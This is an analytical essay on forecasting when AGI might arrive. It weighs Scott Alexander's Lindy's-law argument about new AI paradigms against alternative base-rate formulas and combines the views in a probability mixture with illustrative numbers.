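The working year is an arbitrary threshold, and the horizon describes tasks that a model completes only half the time. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always succeeds at about a third of such tasks, sometimes at another third and never at the rest. Extra attempts help only with the middle group. The tasks are also cleanly specified, unlike most jobs. When Andon Labs put an AI model in charge of a real café in Stockholm, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and on some days there was no food because the model had missed the ordering deadline. No existing measure shows whether models are improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones. A forecaster could therefore be certain that current methods are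 enough and still be uncertain about the date by many years.

### Alexander's reply to people who expect a new paradigm

Genewein and colleagues consider prediction "near impossible" if AGI needs a true paradigm shift. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the essayist Scott Alexander argues that this is no reason to think AGI is far away. He accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI, then asks how large the missing discovery would have to be.

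He pictures AI methods as a family tree and looks for the most recent common ancestor of LLMs and AGI. The brain is a neural network, so AGI will very likely be one too. He thinks it will probably also use deep learning, as a reasonable way to implement the brain's kind of learning on computers. Critics such as LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus usually say the field went wrong at the transformer or the LLM. The missing discovery might then be about as large as the transformer, or at most as large as deep learning.

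To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If t₀ years have passed since the last discovery of a given size, the chance of another within t more years is

t ÷ (t₀ + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance reaches 50 per cent after nine more years. It reaches 25 per cent after three, because 3 ÷ (9 + 3) = 0.25. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives 50 per cent after 16 years and 25 per cent after a little over five years.

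He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another discovery of this size should see a 25 per cent chance of it within three to five years. People who expect LLMs to become AGI think that will happen in about the same period. So doubting that LLMs are enough for AGI doesn't imply that AGI is a long way off.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula has a respectable derivation. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, supposes that an event has a constant chance k of happening per unit of time, but that nobody knows k. If every value from 0 to some maximum K is equally likely, the chance that the event has not happened by time T is the average over all of them:

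(1/K) ∫₀ᴷ e^(−kT) dk = (1 − e^(−KT)) ÷ KT ≈ 1 ÷ KT

The approximation holds once KT is large. Dividing the value at t₀ + t by the value at t₀ gives the chance of waiting a further t years:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Subtracting this from 1 gives Alexander's formula. The process stays the same over time, so a long wait is only evidence that k is small.

The curve has a very long tail. Starting from the transformer, the median wait is nine more years, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the wait will exceed 81 years, and the average wait is infinite. The derivation also requires that k could be very close to zero. Ord shows that the effect eventually fades if a forecaster is sure that discoveries come at some minimum rate.

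The astrophysicist Richard Gott made the same rule famous by applying it to subjects as different as Broadway plays and the human species. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the rule is suitable only for things with "no identifiable time scales". In 1996 Gott applied it to the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917. The rule gave them a 10 per cent chance of winning by 2005. Giving each of 30 teams an equal chance every year raises that to 26 per cent, and the White Sox won in 2005. One win proves little, but the second estimate is better because it takes into account the number of teams, which Gott's rule leaves out. AI forecasters also know more than the date of the last discovery.

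### Which landmarks to count

Alexander's own list has six landmarks. The table applies his formula to each, taking 1955 for his "1950s".

| Landmark | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1950s | 71 years | 24 years | 71 years |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years |
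| Transformer and LLM, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Training on human feedback and chatbots, 2022 | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |

The choice of landmark changes the answer by a factor of more than 30. Some of this variation is reasonable, since larger discoveries should be rarer. But nobody knows which row describes the discovery that AGI needs, and each row relies on a single date. In the comments on the Astral Codex Ten essay, one reader notes that the same method in 2018 would have predicted another transformer-sized advance in about a year. Another applies the method to the 300,000 years people have lived without AGI and forecasts it for the year 302026.

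Several commenters suggested using the whole list of past discoveries, as one would for any repeated event. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, give a formula for this. If S events have occurred in the T years since the first of them, and they come at a constant but unknown rate, the chance of at least one more within t years is

1 − (1 + t/T)^(−S)

With one event, this is Lindy's law again. With Alexander's list, it gives:

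| Landmarks counted | Number | Years covered | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 6 | 71 | 3.5 years | 8.7 years |
| Only those since 2010 | 4 | 16 | 1.2 years | 3.0 years |
| Only the first four, up to the transformer | 4 | 71 | 5.3 years | 13.4 years |

(A more cautious version, which ignores the first event, lengthens these waits by 21 to 37 per cent.)

The last row is the fairest comparison for predicting another advance as important as the transformer, provided the three earlier landmarks were at least that important. It gives a 25 per cent chance within about five years, while Alexander gives the same chance within three. His figure is therefore somewhat optimistic about speed but not absurd, and the choice between the two formulas matters less than the choice of landmarks. Sevilla and Erdil's estimates for large earthquakes in Chile depended much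 less on which past events they used. They put the chance of another before 2030 at 52 per cent using only the latest date, 62 per cent using the last three and 56 per cent using the last fourteen. But they could define a large earthquake as one of magnitude 8 or more, and there is no such scale for discoveries in AI.

The gaps between Alexander's last five landmarks are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, so the rate does not look constant. Discoveries may really be speeding up, though models that treat inventions as combinations of earlier ones produce such bursts without any change in how people search. Recent advances may also look bigger now than they will in twenty years. The list also omits backpropagation, which would split the longest gap.

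A discovery as large as the transformer could also fail to be the one AGI needs. All six landmarks were important, and none of them was enough. If only a fraction q of such discoveries would complete AGI, the constant-rate argument behind Lindy's law gives the chance of a suitable one within t years as

qt ÷ (t₀ + qt)

If q is one in three, the 25 per cent point moves from three years to nine. Alexander's argument therefore shows that a new paradigm could come soon, but it is less informative about AGI.

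Applying such rules directly to AGI is harder still, because it has never happened. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* warns that the standard rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, since it starts by giving them a 50 per cent chance in the first period. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a framework by Tom Davidson that treats each calendar year as one attempt to build AGI and lets the forecaster choose the starting chance, c. In its simplest form, the chance for next year after n failures is

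1 ÷ (1/c + n)

After 70 years without AGI since the field got its name in 1956, a starting probability of 50 per cent a year falls to 1.4 per cent for next year, and a starting probability of 1 per cent falls to 0.6 per cent. Neither figure reflects what AI can do today, so both are more useful as a check on early forecasts than as a forecast for 2027.

### Research effort and the delay before use

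Alexander considers two reasons his dates might be too early. The easy discoveries may be gone, and a new idea may take years to become useful.

On the first, he replies that fields usually gain researchers as their problems get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained them unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to help. He therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait. The effect of a changing rate is easy to calculate, because Ord extends the derivation to rates that rise or fall as a power of time, t^β. The chance of no discovery becomes

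(t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t))^(β+1)

With the transformer as the starting point, the wait for a 25 per cent chance is 17 months if the rate has been rising in proportion to time (β = 1), three years if it has been constant, and seven years if it has been falling in inverse proportion to the square root of time (β = −½). Alexander's upper limit holds only if effort grows at least fast enough to offset the growing difficulty.

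There is some evidence that it only just does. One researcher told Wiblin that work which took a year of his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, yet progress in the field had stayed roughly constant. Wiblin also said that Anthropic's research staff had grown from tens to thousands without a radical speed-up. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, which weakens that example, but METR measured faster progress in improving LLMs, not in looking for a replacement. Alexander himself writes that leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If so, much of the recent growth in effort should not count towards the search.

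His answer on delay is stronger. The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022, but he says most of the years between went into scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a company that finds a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly train a model the size of a human brain. *Foom & Doom 1* makes the same point about the experts and hardware that had to accumulate before GPT-4. The delay could still be long if the new method runs badly on today's chips, as networks of spiking neurons might, or needs a kind of training data that nobody has collected. A delay of two years would turn Alexander's three to five years into five to seven.

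### Whether a new approach would start where LLMs stop

Alexander also claims, more ambitiously, that forecasters may be able to extrapolate LLM progress even if LLMs never become AGI. In his view, new paradigms have mattered because they let scaling continue after the old ones stopped turning computation into results. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, after which progress will resume from the same point at the same rate.

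The reasoning models of 2024 are the best test so far. Many people believed pretraining had stalled, and the companies soon found a way forward in ideas that were already published, just as he describes. But progress on Epoch's index became two to three times as fast, so a forecaster who had assumed the old pace would have expected today's capabilities years later than they arrived.

Alexander's list also contains a counterexample to quick recovery, the 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010. Researchers lacked computing power for most of that time, so the gap may not be a good guide to the present, but it shows that a field can wait a long time for its next step. Forecasters can easily overlook such waits, because smooth curves come from the cases in which a replacement arrived on time.

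If AI progress hits a wall, less money might be available for finding a way around it. One commenter on the Astral Codex Ten essay expects that a wall would bring an economic crash and far less investment. Another replies that investors just waited when scaling seemed to stall in 2024, and that existing models are useful enough to sustain demand. A third thinks progress would slow gradually over six to twelve months, because companies can keep improving an old base model with further training while they look for a new one.

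Alexander's claim depends most on the assumption that the companies already have the right proposal. If AGI needs an unfamiliar combination of published methods, thousands of well-equipped researchers would have a reason to look for it once progress stalled, and they might find it quickly. But if AGI needs an algorithm nobody has thought of, they would have nothing suitable to try. The claim is therefore much more convincing if AGI's parts have already been published.

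### What Byrnes's view implies

Byrnes expects almost the opposite pattern, in which a new approach goes from obscurity to superintelligence within two years. A forecaster who watched only the curves relating LLMs' computation to their performance would get no warning, because those curves would not apply to the new approach.

*Foom & Doom 1* puts the date at "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025. Byrnes doubts that researchers are close enough to finish sooner, but he points out that LLMs didn't exist in 2018 and had reached GPT-4 by 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater in 2012. Lindy's law gives a much less definite forecast. Applied to the transformer in 2025, it puts the chance of a comparable discovery at 38 per cent before Byrnes's range begins, 37 per cent within it and 24 per cent after it. Byrnes's reasons for his narrower range are mostly his impressions of the research, which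 outsiders can't easily check.

If developers combined an early version with LLMs, as a commenter on his essay expects, progress might speed up but would stay connected to the old trend. Part of Alexander's claim would then hold even if Byrnes is right about the missing algorithm.

### Combining the forecasts

Nobody has to choose one view and forecast as if it were certain. If p is the chance that current methods are enough, the chance of AGI by time t is

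P(AGI by t) = p × F₁(t) + (1 − p) × F₂(t)

F₁ is the forecast assuming that current methods are enough for AGI, and F₂ is the forecast assuming that they aren't. "Current methods" has to include extensions that developers are already working on, such as longer memory. For forecasting, whether a combination of methods is known matters more than whether its parts are. An unknown combination of published parts belongs in F₂, even though it would involve no break in methods, because nobody can predict its date by extrapolating a trend.

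Take some invented numbers for the next five years. Let p be 60 per cent and F₁ also 60 per cent. For F₂, suppose that an unknown combination and an undiscovered algorithm are equally likely to be what is missing, with a 25 per cent chance of AGI in the first case and 5 per cent in the second. F₂ is then 15 per cent, and

0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 42 per cent

For fifteen years, setting F₁ to 90 per cent and F₂ to 50 per cent gives 74 per cent. The table varies one input at a time, over ranges that are also invented but wide enough to cover much disagreement.

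| Input | Range for 5 years | Chance of AGI in 5 years | Range for 15 years | Chance of AGI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 20–90% | 24–56% | 20–90% | 58–86% |
| F₁ | 30–80% | 24–54% | 75–98% | 65–79% |
| F₂ | 2–36% | 37–50% | 20–75% | 62–84% |

Over five years, p and F₁ matter about equally and F₂ matters much less. Over fifteen years, p matters most, but F₂ matters more than F₁ because almost everyone who thinks current methods are enough expects them to have worked by then. Much of the public argument is about whether LLMs can reach AGI in the next few years. For long-term plans, such as a career or a power station, the speed of discovery deserves more of that attention.

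In terms of the formula, Alexander is in effect claiming that F₁ and F₂ are close. If both were 36 per cent, the answer would be 36 per cent whatever anyone thought of LLMs. The further apart they are, the more p matters. The example uses a lower F₂ to allow for discoveries that turn out to be insufficient, and with that gap the dispute over methods matters a great deal. Someone who extends the trend and reports the result is assuming that p is 100 per cent, usually without saying so.

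F₁ and F₂ also affect each other in practice. Better LLMs may help researchers find new methods, so a forecaster who raises F₁ because LLMs are improving quickly should probably raise F₂ a little too.

### Observations that should change p

Time alone will change p. If five years pass without AGI, the example's 60 per cent should fall to

(0.60 × 0.40) ÷ 0.58 ≈ 41 per cent

because AGI's absence would be less surprising if current methods are not enough. More specific observations could move it sooner:

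| Observation | Effect on p |
|---|---|
| An LLM keeps learning on the job for months without losing older skills | Large rise |
| Businesses run by AI compete successfully with those run by people | Rise |
| Models keep improving at clean tasks but stall at messy ones over several generations | Fall |
| Two much larger training runs in a row bring little improvement | Fall |
| A small model of a different kind beats the transformer's scaling curve | Small fall, and a rise in F₂ |

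The size of each change depends on how much more likely the observation is under one view than the other. Suppose a profitable AI-run shop is three times as likely if current methods are enough as if they are not. Seeing one would then raise p from 60 to 82 per cent (odds of 1.5 to 1 become 4.5 to 1), and the five-year chance of AGI in the example from 42 to 52 per cent. The evidence on such work was still mixed in July 2026. Wiblin reports that in a simulated vending-machine business, the best models finished with about $10,000, up from about $1,000 a year earlier, but the test's designers thought a good human player could make over $60,000.

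Progress on continual learning would be especially informative because so many critics name it as the missing piece. But the coding agents of late 2025 show the risk of treating any one ability as a strict requirement. Commentators had said that agents would not do substantial work without continual learning or some other major design change. Wiblin says the agents then became useful with no visible progress on continual learning or world models, apparently through more scaling and reinforcement learning. Anyone who had made that prediction should have raised p, though perhaps only slightly if their definition of AGI requires lasting learning.

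A small model that beats the scaling curve would show that a better method exists, but the old one might still be enough for AGI. That result should lower p substantially only if the new model can do something that LLMs fail to do at any size. In May, a commenter on the Astral Codex Ten essay pointed to a small laboratory's paper on a method that seemed to use data and computation 100 to 1,000 times more efficiently. Others replied that its importance depended on how the method scaled. If tests at several sizes showed the advantage growing, forecasters could raise F₂ years before the method produced a leading model.
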